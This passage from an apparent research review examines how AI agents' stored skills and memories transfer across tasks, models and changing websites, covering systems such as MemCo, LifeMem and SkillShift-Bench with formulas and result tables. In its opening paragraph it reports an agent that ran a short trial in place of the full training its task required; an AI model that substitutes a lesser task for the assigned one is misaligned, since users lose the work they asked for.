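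Entries in any form could mislead the agent. A workflow for writing R code to a file led it to overwrite existing files in a C++ exercise without looking at how they were organised. One insight contained sound advice to check that the necessary data and models exist before starting an expensive experiment, but the agent used it to justify a short trial run in place of the full training that its task required.

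Kim and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that abstraction helps. They split the numerical representation of an entry $m$ into a general part $z_{\text{inv}}$ and a specific part $z_{\text{sp}}$, and model its usefulness for a new task $x$ as

$$U(x,m) \propto \langle e(x), z_{\text{inv}}(m)\rangle - \langle e(x), z_{\text{sp}}(m)\rangle$$

where $e(x)$ represents the task and the angle brackets measure similarity. The specific part enters with a minus sign. If the total size of the representation is fixed, a more abstract entry is therefore always more useful on average. This conclusion depends on the assumption that specific detail is only noise in a new task. The assumption is plausible when two tasks share nothing specific, but tasks in one environment often do share details, such as how to log in.

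### Skills from whole tasks and from parts of tasks

Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, studied tasks that share such details. They tested 11 models on three benchmarks, AppWorld (nine simulated everyday apps), OfficeBench (office documents) and KramaBench (data analysis). One agent worked through each task as a whole and stored one skill from it. Another divided each task into subtasks and stored one skill from each subtask. Both retrieved up to five skills at a time, as either text or Python functions.

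For example, one AppWorld task was to order all the weightlifting benches in a shopping cart. The function stored from the whole task had that product as its default search term. The functions stored from the subtasks handled logging in, filtering the cart and placing an order, which an agent also needs to do for other purchases.

| Agent | No store | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
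| Skills from whole tasks | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Skills from subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

On average, skills from whole tasks lowered success compared with having no store, while skills from subtasks raised it. Nearly half of the 4.1-point loss from whole-task code skills comes from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose success on AppWorld fell from 27.3% to 1.0%. It stopped within two steps in 69% of the tasks because it called one stored function and treated the task as complete.

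The two agents worked differently, so Feng, Bijoy and colleagues checked whether the skills themselves made the difference. They gave the whole-task agent the skills from subtasks and ran it on two models. Its success was 9.9 points higher on average than with its own skills. Part of this gain probably comes from avoiding the collapse of GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two models. Compared with no store, the agent did 12.4 points better on AppWorld and about the same on the other two benchmarks.

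Whole-task skills can also hurt a strong model. On AppWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.1% of tasks with no store, 58.0% with whole-task text skills and 52.3% with whole-task code skills. When it worked in subtasks, its success rose from 68.3% with no store to 72.4% with text skills and 77.5% with code skills. Code did better than text here, although text did better on average across models.

The study also measures what makes a skill useful. Let $c_j$ be the similarity between a skill $s$ and the $j$th of $N$ task descriptions, and let $d$ be the similarity between two tasks picked at random. Then

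$$\text{specificity}(s) = P\big(d \leq \max(c_1, \dots, c_N)\big)$$

$$\text{abstractness}(s) = \frac{\exp H\left(\text{softmax}(c/\tau)\right)}{N}$$

Specificity is high when the skill resembles at least one task more closely than tasks usually resemble one another. Abstractness is high when the skill is about equally similar to many tasks. $H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly the similarity is spread, and the constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how much small differences count. A skill that names one product is specific but not abstract. Advice to "work carefully" is abstract, but it isn't close enough to any task to be specific.

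As either property increased, the success of the agent that used subtasks rose and then fell, but it rose steadily with the product of the two. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues then split libraries of skills into halves with high and low products and gave an agent one half at a time. The agent did better with the high-product half in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points.

This result conflicts with the idea that a more abstract entry is always better. The two studies can both be right, because Kim and colleagues moved entries between kinds of programming, where few details recur, while Feng, Bijoy and colleagues tested new tasks in the same apps and files, where a detail has a good chance of being useful again.

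### Skills in other jobs and on other robot tasks

A change of purpose can make a skill less effective even when the file format stays the same. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks for six professional roles. In one test, they revised a skill for working with PDF files based on attempts at one role's tasks. Revising it for project managers raised scores on their tasks by 11.7 points, and revising it for data scientists raised scores on theirs by 6.2 points. Each revised skill lowered scores on the other role's tasks by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

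Belikova and colleagues explain that a project manager needs summaries of PDFs, while a data scientist needs to extract data from them. The result covers one skill and two roles. The losses are probably measured against the unrevised skill, as in the paper's other tests of revision, so they do not show that an agent would do better with no skill.

Gains on the source tasks did not reliably predict gains on other tasks. Revising skills from a single task with a method called EvoSkill raised scores by 14.9 points on the training data but lowered them by 2.7 points on held-out tasks. Another method, Hermes, lowered held-out scores by 1.4 points when it learned from one task and raised them by 18.0 points when it learned from five. However, two of the five methods did slightly worse on held-out tasks with five source tasks than with one.

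Experiments with late-2026 models and robots give mixed results. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents controlling a simulated robot arm one skill package from a different task. Each package combined written guidance, code and records of earlier attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on the first try in 44% of runs with a package, compared with 30% without one, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 56%, compared with 60%. With 50 runs per condition, either difference could be due to chance.

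The agents did become faster, with the average run falling from 86.0 to 66.3 minutes for Sol and from 77.0 to 43.5 minutes for Opus 5. These averages include failed runs, which an agent may cut short, so they don't measure speed alone. But a drop of more than half an hour suggests that Opus 5 had less to work out.

The tasks were often similar. For instance, a skill for putting two cans in a basket was reused for putting cheese and butter in a basket. All the tasks used a simulated arm with the same controls, so a script that lowers the gripper until it touches the table could be useful in many of them.

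A skill from the same task helped Sol far more, raising its first-try success from 27.5% to 67.5%. When Xie and colleagues then let agents add up to two skills from other tasks, first-try success rose by 5 to 12.5 points for three of the four models, but Sol's fell to 52.5%. Sol also depended heavily on the code in its same-task skills. Without it, Sol's first-try success was only 15.0%, while the other three models' rates changed by 2.5 points or less. This doesn't contradict the losses from whole-task code on AppWorld, because here the code came from the same task and the agent had written guidance on how to adapt it.

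*PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge store for a real two-armed robot, in which local knowledge is kept separate from reusable knowledge. One level holds facts about the robot and its workspace, another records which approaches failed and why, and another holds whole programs and smaller routines. An agent that reuses a routine from an earlier task must retest it in the current environment. The system's average success rate on eight physical tasks was 91.1%, but this figure pools attempts that the agents made while still revising each program, so it does not measure transfer.

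### Stores read by a different model

A store can also move to a different model while the tasks stay the same. In Xie and colleagues' simulated tests, Kimi K3 succeeded on the first try in 12% of runs without skills and in 42% to 66% with skills written by one of four other models. On a real robot, skills from GPT-6 Astra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success on easy tasks from 4 of 30 trials to 21 of 30. These gains are large partly because the skills came from the same tasks the second model was tested on. When Kim and colleagues changed both the model and the kind of task, the gains were much smaller. GPT-5-mini averaged 51.5% on three benchmarks with no store, 51.8% with insights written by DeepSeek V3.2, 52.8% with insights written by Qwen3-Coder, and 54.3% with its own. Belikova and colleagues found that skills worked best across models when they drew on several models' attempts. Such skills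 scored 73.1% in testing, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's attempts. Using several models' attempts may make it easier to separate what the task requires from one model's habits.

### Detail and distance

Detailed stored context helps most when the new task needs the same steps as the old one, and it can hurt when even one necessary step changes. How similar two tasks are therefore depends less on their subjects than on the steps and software they share. Putting a bowl away and putting a clean bowl away look almost identical, but copying the procedure for one to the other fails. An agent can test a small edit the same way in competition problems and repository repairs, even though these tasks seem very different.

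Dividing experience into shorter procedures avoids part of the problem, because an agent can reuse the steps for logging in without also reusing a plan to buy weightlifting benches. But in ALFWorld, the agent did worse with separate insights than with bundles when it retrieved them only once. Hu and colleagues suggest that splitting the bundles broke up strategies whose steps belonged together.

None of these experiments tested the same trajectories and insights in settings increasingly different from the original, such as a new task, a similar website and a different domain. The expectation that insights gain an advantage over trajectories as settings become less similar therefore rests on comparing studies that used different models, tasks and scoring. The way the copied procedures failed makes this plausible, but the size of the advantage in very different settings is unknown. The small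 gains in programming came from benchmarks that shared a command line, and an agent that moves to unfamiliar software may gain even less.

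## Ways of building a store so that it can be carried over

Developers can process stored entries so that only the general parts are carried over to a new environment, or they can keep only the method for building a store and have the agent build a new one there. Both approaches have raised success rates. But most tests of carried-over entries used environments much like the old ones, and some agents did worse after exploring a new environment than without exploring it.

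### How MemCo decides what to share

Liao and colleagues built MemCo, which serves several agents that work in different environments. Each agent has a local store, and all the agents read a shared one. After each attempt at a task, MemCo records what the agent did in each state and what happened next. It then extracts candidate entries, such as workflows, conditions under which an action works, and fixes for common failures. The detailed record stays in the local store.

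Next, MemCo removes names and places from the candidates. In the kettle example, an agent takes kettle 1 from counter 2, fills it at sink 1 and heats it on a stove burner. The location stays local, and the rest becomes a procedure for any object that can hold water and be heated: find a water source, fill the object, move it to a heating device and heat it. This step relies on a benchmark-specific mapping from objects to roles.

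Entries from different agents count as the same entry if their conditions, actions and outcomes match exactly. For example, one agent may wash a cloth in a kitchen sink and another may wash soap in a bathroom basin. Both experiences are recorded as "find a water source, clean the object, put it in its destination", so they count as evidence for the same entry.

MemCo counts at most one vote on an entry from each episode. For a workflow, the vote is in favour if the steps led to the expected progress, and against if the workflow applied but failed. With $n^+$ votes in favour, $n^-$ against and $s = n^+ + n^-$ in total, the entry's score is

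$$W = \frac{n^+ + \frac{z^2}{2} - z\sqrt{\frac{n^+ n^-}{s} + \frac{z^2}{4}}}{s + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.645$$

Each entry's score is the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of how often the entry holds. The score rises with the share of favourable votes and, for a given share, with the number of votes. An entry joins the shared store if it scores at least 0.35. The 95% figure is valid only if episodes are independent, and Liao and colleagues do not claim that they are.

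| Votes in favour | Share in favour | Score | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.27 | No |
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.43 | Yes |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.53 | Yes |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 0.25 | No |
| 11 of 20 | 55% | 0.37 | Yes |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.74 | Yes |

An entry with 18 votes out of 20 scores higher than one with three out of three, because three episodes are weak evidence. Both pass the threshold of 0.35 that Liao and colleagues chose, while a threshold of 0.6 would admit only the first. The 0.35 threshold is lenient about reliability, since it admits an entry that failed in 9 of 20 episodes. It mainly keeps out entries that rest on a single episode.

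In its final check, just before an agent acts, MemCo drops entries that contradict the current state or call for an action the agent can't take. It then fills the roles in a shared entry with objects from the current environment. For an agent cleaning soap in a bathroom, the water source becomes the basin and the destination becomes the vanity. An instruction to go to the kitchen sink matches nothing in the bathroom, so MemCo leaves it out.

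### MemCo's results on new room layouts

In the ALFWorld test, four agents each built a local store from 100 tasks in one kind of room: kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms or bathrooms. Every agent then attempted the same 77 tasks in familiar layouts and 70 in held-out layouts, without adding to the stores. The table gives mean success and standard deviation over three runs. G-Memory, another system for sharing experience, scored highest of the four systems compared with MemCo in five of the six rows.

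| Model | Layouts | No store | G-Memory | MemCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Familiar | 60.3 ± 4.7% | 62.2 ± 2.3% | 84.2 ± 2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Held-out | 46.3 ± 3.8% | 53.8 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Familiar | 28.6 ± 3.1% | 42.2 ± 2.6% | 40.3 ± 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Held-out | 35.7 ± 2.8% | 49.3 ± 1.9% | 50.0 ± 2.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Familiar | 79.7 ± 1.4% | 86.7 ± 2.9% | 96.6 ± 1.8% |
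| Qwen3-32B | Held-out | 79.7 ± 1.8% | 87.2 ± 2.7% | 97.5 ± 1.5% |

With the two Qwen models, MemCo's lead is well outside the spread between runs. With GPT-4o-mini, it did about as well as G-Memory.

The held-out layouts are new arrangements of the same four kinds of room. An agent that learned in kitchens has to work in bathrooms, but another agent has already added bathroom experience to the shared store. In every test, the store included experience from all four kinds of room. The results therefore show transfer to new rooms of known kinds, which is less than the phrase "unseen environments" in the paper's title might suggest.

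Much of the gain also comes from finishing tasks in fewer steps. The agents in the table had 30 steps per task. When Liao and colleagues allowed 50, Qwen3-32B with no store reached 92.2% on familiar layouts and 95.7% on held-out ones, compared with 96.4% and 100% for MemCo. A store that saves steps is still useful, but the agent could have found most of the information this one supplied if it had more steps.

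Liao and colleagues also changed what the Qwen3-32B agents read while keeping the local stores fixed.

| Entries given to the agent | Familiar layouts | Held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 96.4% | 89.6% |
| Shared only | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Both, with MemCo's selection | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Five from each store, without that selection | 86.7% | 81.8% |

Local entries became less useful in new layouts but shared entries did not, as one would expect if MemCo had separated local facts from general procedures correctly. The selection step, which gave agents on held-out layouts fewer than two entries at a time on average, made an even larger difference. Without it, these agents did barely better than agents with no store. Ranking entries by simple word matching instead of MemCo's relevance score lowered performance by at most 1.6 points, so the benefit of selection probably comes from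 removing entries that don't fit.

The evidence for the Wilson rule itself is weaker. When Liao and colleagues instead promoted entries on the plain share of favourable votes, the shared store grew from 426 entries to 736, and success fell by 2.3 points on familiar layouts and 1.4 on held-out ones. But the Wilson score with a threshold of 0.25 gave a store of 735 entries, which must have been almost the same ones, and success was 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than with the plain share. If nearly identical stores can differ by that much, the Wilson rule's advantage may be mostly noise.

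MemCo also needs an interface that reports the state, the available actions and the agent's progress in a standard form. All four of its benchmarks are text-based or symbolic, so such an interface is fairly easy to provide. Someone would have to write one before MemCo could work on an ordinary website.

### Grouping experience before writing skills

MemCo combines entries after extracting them. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead sort whole trajectories into groups, then have a language model write one skill for each group. They argue that skills written from an unsorted collection mix unrelated experience.

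When a new trajectory arrives, LifeMem finds the four most similar ones it already holds. A small language model decides whether the new trajectory follows the same workflow as one of their groups or should start its own. The trajectories in a group may come from different environments. To check whether a group has become too mixed, LifeMem represents each of its $n$ trajectories as a vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ of length one and calculates the length of their average:

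$$R = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i \right\rVert$$

$R$ is 1 when all the vectors point the same way, and it falls as they spread out. LifeMem splits a group when it has more than 50 trajectories and its $R$ is below 0.95. While working on a task, the agent reads similar trajectories from the same environment, along with the skills from their groups.

Qiu and colleagues had agents learn from ten environments in turn, including simulated houses, online shops and data analysis. GPT-4o-mini then averaged 44.1 points across the test sets with LifeMem, 28.8 with no store, and 33.2 with AutoSkill, which writes skills without grouping trajectories first. Trajectories alone gave most of the gain, with a score of 42.8, compared with 37.6 for skills alone.

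Skills mattered more on tasks the agents had not trained for. In one test, agents with experience of customer service for a shop did the same job for an airline. GPT-4o-mini solved 32% of the airline tasks with no store, 26% with a system that retrieves raw trajectories, and 38% with LifeMem's skills, whether or not it also had trajectories. This fits the evidence that abstract entries transfer better, but the airline set has only 50 tasks, so the skills' gain over no store is three tasks.

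The evidence for grouping is less clear. In a second test, agents moved from answering questions with Wikipedia to checking facts with it. GPT-4o-mini scored 49% with either LifeMem or AutoSkill, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 46% with LifeMem and 36% with AutoSkill. Grouping also did not fully protect the store when tasks from all the environments arrived in random order, and GPT-4o-mini's average with LifeMem fell from 44.1 to 39.6.

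### One memory design for different kinds of work

A memory system's design may also fail to transfer, even if each environment gets its own entries. *PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system optimised for long conversations does not readily suit web navigation, and vice versa. An agent that recommends recipes needs facts about the user's diet, while an agent on an unfamiliar shopping site needs to know how to search, filter and check out.

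This motivates their new design, but they did not test it directly, because they ran no conversation-specific system on WebArena. The nearest evidence concerns A-MEM, a general-purpose system. An agent with A-MEM solved 44.3% of later tasks on the shopping site and 38.5% on GitLab, about the same as the 43.6% and 39.2% it solved with no store. With Agent Workflow Memory, the agent solved only 28.2% and 27.3%, and a mismatch between design and task can't explain that result because Agent Workflow Memory was designed for the web.

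PlugMem stores facts and procedures separately and links each one to the experience it came from. A language model condenses whatever the agent retrieves into a short note. On WebArena the notes averaged 301 tokens, compared with 8,733 for plain retrieval of past experience. Yang and colleagues used the same system for conversations, questions about Wikipedia and web tasks, and on all three it beat the alternatives they tested.

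With PlugMem, the agent solved 58.4% of WebArena's later tasks on the shopping site and 55.2% on GitLab, after Yang and colleagues had added 23 human demonstrations for the shop and 18 for GitLab. Without the demonstrations, it solved 52.3% and 51.0%, still well above the results with no store. PlugMem's design worked for several kinds of task, but these experiments do not show that its entries would help on a new website, because the later tasks used the same sites and templates as the earlier ones.

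### Exploring before the first task

Even if a store's design works in every environment, the agent still needs content to put in it. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) have an agent explore each website before it receives any task. A language model invents ten users with different aims, such as a first-time visitor who tries to search for flights without choosing a date. The agent acts as each user for up to 30 steps. After every action, a model writes a rule about what happened, for instance that clicking "Go" opens a calendar. Another model removes trivial and repeated rules, and the agent reads the rest whenever it works on that site.

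On WebArena, exploring raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini from 12% to 18% and of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, from 17% to 20%. Results for GPT-4.1 were more mixed.

| Site | Tasks | GPT-4.1, no store | GPT-4.1, after exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| Online shop | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Forum | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
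| Several sites at once | 48 | 2% | 23% |

Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 improved from 30% to 35% overall, but weighting the rates in the table by the number of tasks gives averages of 33.8% and 34.6%, a gain of less than one point. The same calculation for the other two models matches the reported figures. The jump on tasks that span several sites also calls for caution, because GPT-4.1's starting rate of 2% looks unusually low. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, solved 12% of these tasks both with and without exploring.

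Chen and colleagues suggest that on simple sites the agent could guess most of what the rules contain, while the longer input may distract it. That could explain the loss on the online shop, but it fits GitLab less well, because Feng and colleagues' environment maps helped most there.

The quality of the exploration matters too. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let different models explore three text-based simulations for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions each explorer found. Another model, always Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks with a summary of what the explorer had learned.

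| Explorer | Share found | Change in success, compared with no exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |

The small models often stopped early or repeated themselves, and their summaries, on balance, slightly lowered success. Explorations of only ten steps also lowered success. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B both to complete tasks and to explore widely, exploring first raised its success from 77.2% to 79.5%. Exploring first did not help a version trained only on tasks.

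In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o mini performed as well with rules from its own exploration as with rules from GPT-4.1's exploration. This may be because the invented users pushed it to try different things, which a weak explorer rarely does unprompted.

More recent models can still benefit from stored context. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combined two strong open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, in a system that sets itself practice tasks, checks the results and saves what it learns. On 82 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer work, this practice raised the average score from 72.0% to 79.0% and the number of fully completed tasks from 31 to 35. On 67 tasks from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, it added only one completed task.

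RSIAgent knows the target task while it explores, so these results measure preparation for a particular task and don't show how well an agent can prepare for unknown ones. Narrow exploration could hurt, as in Ye and colleagues' study. On four tasks that Zhu and colleagues examined closely, practising a variety of things and then concentrating on difficult ones gave an average score of 74.5%, compared with 56.5% for going straight to the difficult ones. On two of the four tasks, going straight to the difficult ones was worse than not exploring at all.

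### When exploring is too expensive or unsafe

Chen and colleagues' method uses about 7 million tokens per website. That is about 37,000 tokens per task across the 187 tasks on WebArena's shopping site, but 700,000 per task for an agent with only ten tasks to do. RSIAgent tailors its rehearsals to one task, so the tokens they use are even harder to spread across tasks.

Some systems reduce the effort of exploring by choosing when to do it. According to the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), one phone agent explores only when it is new to an environment. The agent in *ProactiveVLA* (2026), which acts in physical scenes, attempts its assigned task first. It then uses any remaining turns to learn how objects work, what changes it can make to the scene, and how to combine actions.

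On a live website, exploring can also do damage. *WebOperator* (2025) separates safe actions, such as scrolling, opening a menu or following a link, from destructive ones that change lasting data, such as submitting a form. An agent cannot always undo these. Repeated attempts can cause trouble even when each one is harmless; *AI Agent Systems* (2026), another survey, warns that retries may trigger rate limits or lock the account.

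Blocking the last step of a task makes some exploration safer. *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of 153 everyday tasks on live websites, intercepts the request that would place an order or send an application. People have to identify that request for each task beforehand, which they can't do for an agent that is exploring freely. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that this method can't make safe, such as those with several irreversible steps or uncontrolled changes to account settings.

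An agent restricted to safe actions can learn where a shop's controls are, but it can't learn what happens after pressing "Place order". A private copy of the site, like those in WebArena, would let it find out safely. Most users of a public website have no such copy, so their agents could not safely explore as freely as Chen and colleagues' did.

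## What happens when the environment changes after the store was built

Agents solve fewer tasks on a website after it changes, whether or not they have a store, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from stale entries, which were correct when written but no longer are. Only a few experiments have compared outdated skills with no skills. Outdated skills did harm in some of these experiments and still helped in others.

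### Three points at which a stored procedure can fail

Chen, Zhou and Li built SkillShift-Bench, which keeps a task the same while changing the site around it. It tests three points at which a stored procedure can fail. The agent may use the procedure in the wrong situation, it may not find the procedure's target on the page, or something may stop its action from taking effect. In each of their examples, an agent with stored skills first solved a task on Magento, software for running online shops, then failed the same task after the site changed.

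One task asked for the total payment of the last five completed orders. On the old version of Magento, the agent looked through the list of orders and found the right total in five steps. On the new version, where the list had moved, the agent skipped the search and reported an out-of-date total after a single action.

In another task, the agent had to find the number of the newest pending order, and it had stored skills for opening the order list and filtering it by status. The researchers then edited the page's code to change the status filter from a selection menu to a table header. The agent kept trying to select an option from the header and got an error each time until it ran out of steps.

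The last task was to find product reviews containing the word "decent", which normally took three or four steps. This time a pop-up covered the page and blocked every click. The agent noticed a problem and asked whether it could proceed, but it never closed the pop-up, and after ten steps it had no answer to the task.

Chen and colleagues looked at all the Magento tasks that one agent lost in these ways. The agent ran out of steps on 26 of the 29 tasks it lost to pop-ups and 9 of the 10 it lost to altered pages, but on only 6 of the 13 it lost to the new version. On the other 7 it stopped by itself, often with a wrong answer. These failures are probably the most troublesome for a user, because a wrong total is harder to notice than an agent running out of steps.

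### Results on changed websites

SkillShift-Bench has 355 tasks on self-hosted copies of GitLab, Magento and WordPress. GitLab changes from version 12.0.0 to 16.0.6, a gap of four years. Magento changes from version 1.9.3 to 2.4.6, which has different menus, tables, forms and steps for saving a product. On WordPress, only the theme changes, so the pages have a new layout and new code but the same content.

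The agents learn skills on the old version and then attempt the tasks on both the old and the new version. Each version is tested unmodified, with altered pages, and with a pop-up, which makes six conditions. For the altered pages, the researchers keep the text and functions but change the styling and spacing, and they change or remove the identifiers that programs use to find elements. The pop-up covers the screen until the agent closes it, and it does not reappear during the task. The researchers checked by hand that every task had a solution in all six conditions.

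The researchers tested four ways of learning skills. Agent Workflow Memory puts written workflows in the prompt. ASI turns successful attempts into Python functions, which the agent can call like any other action. SkillWeaver explores the site, practises, and writes functions based on what worked. WALT looks for things the site itself can do, such as searching or filtering, and turns each into a tool. The table gives average success rates over the three sites and three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5).

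| Method | Old version | Old, altered pages | Old, pop-up | New version | New, altered pages | New, pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 50.1% | 43.4% | 22.5% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 16.9% |
| ASI | 53.7% | 48.8% | 24.4% | 41.8% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 28.8% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 13.9% | 9.7% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 43.5% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 32.7% | 19.1% |

Every method did worse on the new version. WALT lost 6 points, Agent Workflow Memory 9, ASI 12 and SkillWeaver 17. But a single pop-up on the old version hurt every method more than the move to the new one did. It cut ASI's success by more than half on the pages where the agent had learned its skills.

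The losses to pop-ups are therefore weak evidence about the effect of stale entries. A pop-up doesn't make anything in the store false, and a skill written before it appeared could not have included a step for closing it. The limit of about ten steps also made pop-ups more damaging, since it left agents little time to recover. On the old version of Magento, ASI's success rate was no lower when the pop-up came back on every page (18.0%) than when it appeared once (17.0%), presumably because most of the affected attempts had already failed at the first one. On the new version, the returning pop-up lowered success from 16.7% to 7.9%.

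### How much of the fall comes from stale skills

Chen and colleagues interpret the falls as a sign that skills can remain relevant to a task while their steps no longer work on the page. But they did not run the same agents without skills, and the changed pages may simply be harder. Let $A$ be the old version of a site, $B$ the new one and $S_A$ the store built on the old one. The store's gain over no store is then

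$$G_A = \text{Acc}_A(S_A) - \text{Acc}_A(\varnothing), \qquad G_B = \text{Acc}_B(S_A) - \text{Acc}_B(\varnothing)$$

and the fall in success has two parts:

$$\text{Acc}_A(S_A) - \text{Acc}_B(S_A) = \big[\text{Acc}_A(\varnothing) - \text{Acc}_B(\varnothing)\big] + \big[G_A - G_B\big]$$

The first bracket is how much harder the new version is for an agent with no store, and the second is how much value the store has lost. Suppose an agent's success falls from 54% to 42%, roughly as ASI's did, and that without skills it would have fallen from 45% to 38%. Harder pages then account for 7 of the 12 percentage points and stale skills for 5. The old skills still add 4 points on the new version, so deleting them would be a mistake. They do harm only if $G_B$ is negative, which nobody can tell from the 54% and 42% alone.

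The number of skill calls roughly limits how large the second part can be. ASI's agents called a skill 0.18 times per task on the old versions and 0.10 times on the new ones. With GPT-5 mini, they made 0.05 and 0.04 calls per task, so at most 5% of attempts on the old versions and 4% on the new ones involved a skill. Success with that model fell from 52.8% to 42.8%. Even if every call on the old versions had turned a failure into a success, and every call on the new versions had done the reverse, skill calls would explain only 9 of those 10 points. Few calls are likely to have had such an effect, so most of the fall probably has another cause. The description of a skill might also mislead an agent that never calls it, and this limit doesn't include that effect.

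Results on Magento also suggest that success depends heavily on the pages themselves. Agent Workflow Memory's success rate rose from 32.5% on the old version to 49.1% on the new one, even though its workflows came from the old version. The simplest explanation is that this agent finds the newer pages easier to use, enough to outweigh any loss from using old workflows. ASI's success rate on Magento, averaged over three runs, fell by only 3 points.

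Chen and colleagues had ASI learn new skills on the changed Magento site, which should help if stale skills are the main problem. On the new version with altered pages, agents solved 35.1% of tasks with the new skills and 36.8% with the old ones. With a pop-up, they solved 14.9% with the new skills and 16.7% with the old. The percentages fit a set of 114 tasks, so each gap is two tasks and could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that no library written in advance can deal with a pop-up that appears later. That is true of pop-ups, but the agents may also have used both libraries too rarely for the choice between them to matter much. The paper doesn't compare new and old skills on the new version without altered pages or pop-ups, where new skills would have had the best chance of helping.

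SkillWeaver provides the best evidence in the benchmark that stale skills do matter. Its agents called far more skills than the others, 1.13 per task on the old versions and 1.45 on the new ones, and their success rate halved on the new versions. Among the three methods with skills that an agent can call, the more skills the agents called on the old versions, the more their success rate fell, with WALT lowest on both measures, ASI next and SkillWeaver highest. Three methods are too few to establish a pattern, particularly as each runs in its own agent program. SkillWeaver's agents were also the weakest on the old versions, and a weak agent may cope worse with any change.

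### Changed pages without a store

Agents with no store also struggle on altered pages. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. The agents saw the page and their history on the current task, but nothing from earlier tasks. Each task had a clean version and six disturbed ones, and a program counted the milestones the agent reached, such as opening the right page or filling in a required field. The middle column below shows the average results for the eight models.

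| Condition | Milestones reached, average of eight models | Milestones reached, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| Distorted layout | 45.8% | 49.1% |
| Redundant and misleading page code | 49.9% | 49.6% |
| Actions that fail at random | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 39.8% |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31.3% | 29.0% |
| Double click needed, no notice | 26.2% | 23.4% |

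All eight models did worse in all six disturbed conditions. Graduate students reached every milestone in every condition, averaging no more than about ten steps, so the disturbances didn't make the tasks very difficult for a person. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may cope better.

On StressWeb, altered pages lowered these agents' scores by about 4 to 8 points. In SkillShift-Bench, altering the old version's pages lowered the scores of the four skill-learning methods by 3 to 7 points. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks measure success differently and alter pages in different ways, but it gives no sign that stored skills made agents more fragile when only a page's appearance and code changed. Pop-ups lowered agents' scores by 11 points on StressWeb and ASI's score by 29 points on SkillShift-Bench, but these drops are harder to compare because agents on StressWeb had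 100 steps for each task and got credit for partial progress.

The double-click results show that an agent can have wrong expectations even when its store is empty. On some controls, a single click now only selected an item, and the agent had to click twice to open it. The models had presumably learned from their training data that one click is enough. A notice on the page explaining the new rule raised the average score by only 5 points.

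Knowledge from training can also become too specific to one version of a site. Ishmam and Marino's benchmark, TimeWarp, has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different eras. Some old versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, and their long articles have no table of contents. Some modern ones have an icon in place of a search button, or pop-up advertisements. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version, which makes 1,386 tasks.

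Agents that worked from screenshots were more sensitive to the site's version than agents that read the page as text, but the text-based agents also became brittle after training on a single version. Training had the same weakness here as a store built on one version of a site. It is also harder to correct, because an outdated detail such as the location of the search box can't be looked up and edited in a model's weights as it can in a store.

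### Outdated skills compared with no skills

Three papers from late 2026 include the comparison that SkillShift-Bench lacks. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) tested skills before and after a change in four task settings with two models. After the change, skills that had been useful could lower success by more than 10 percentage points compared with having no skill, or raise the cost of a task by nearly 40%. In other cases, agents succeeded as often as before, but the skills saved them less work. The effect depended on which details were out of date and how well the agent could compensate by observing its current environment.

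The 10 points and the 40% appear to be among the worst outcomes, so a typical loss is probably smaller. Still, they show that $G_B$ can be negative for a skill that used to help. The rise in cost is easy to overlook because most of the experiments on changed environments report success rates first. Cost may rise because the agent follows an old procedure, sees it fail and then has to work out the task for itself.

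The loss from an outdated skill is also larger when measured against an up-to-date skill than against no skill. Repairing the outdated parts raised accuracy by up to 67 points, though this gain and the largest loss against no skill may come from different settings.

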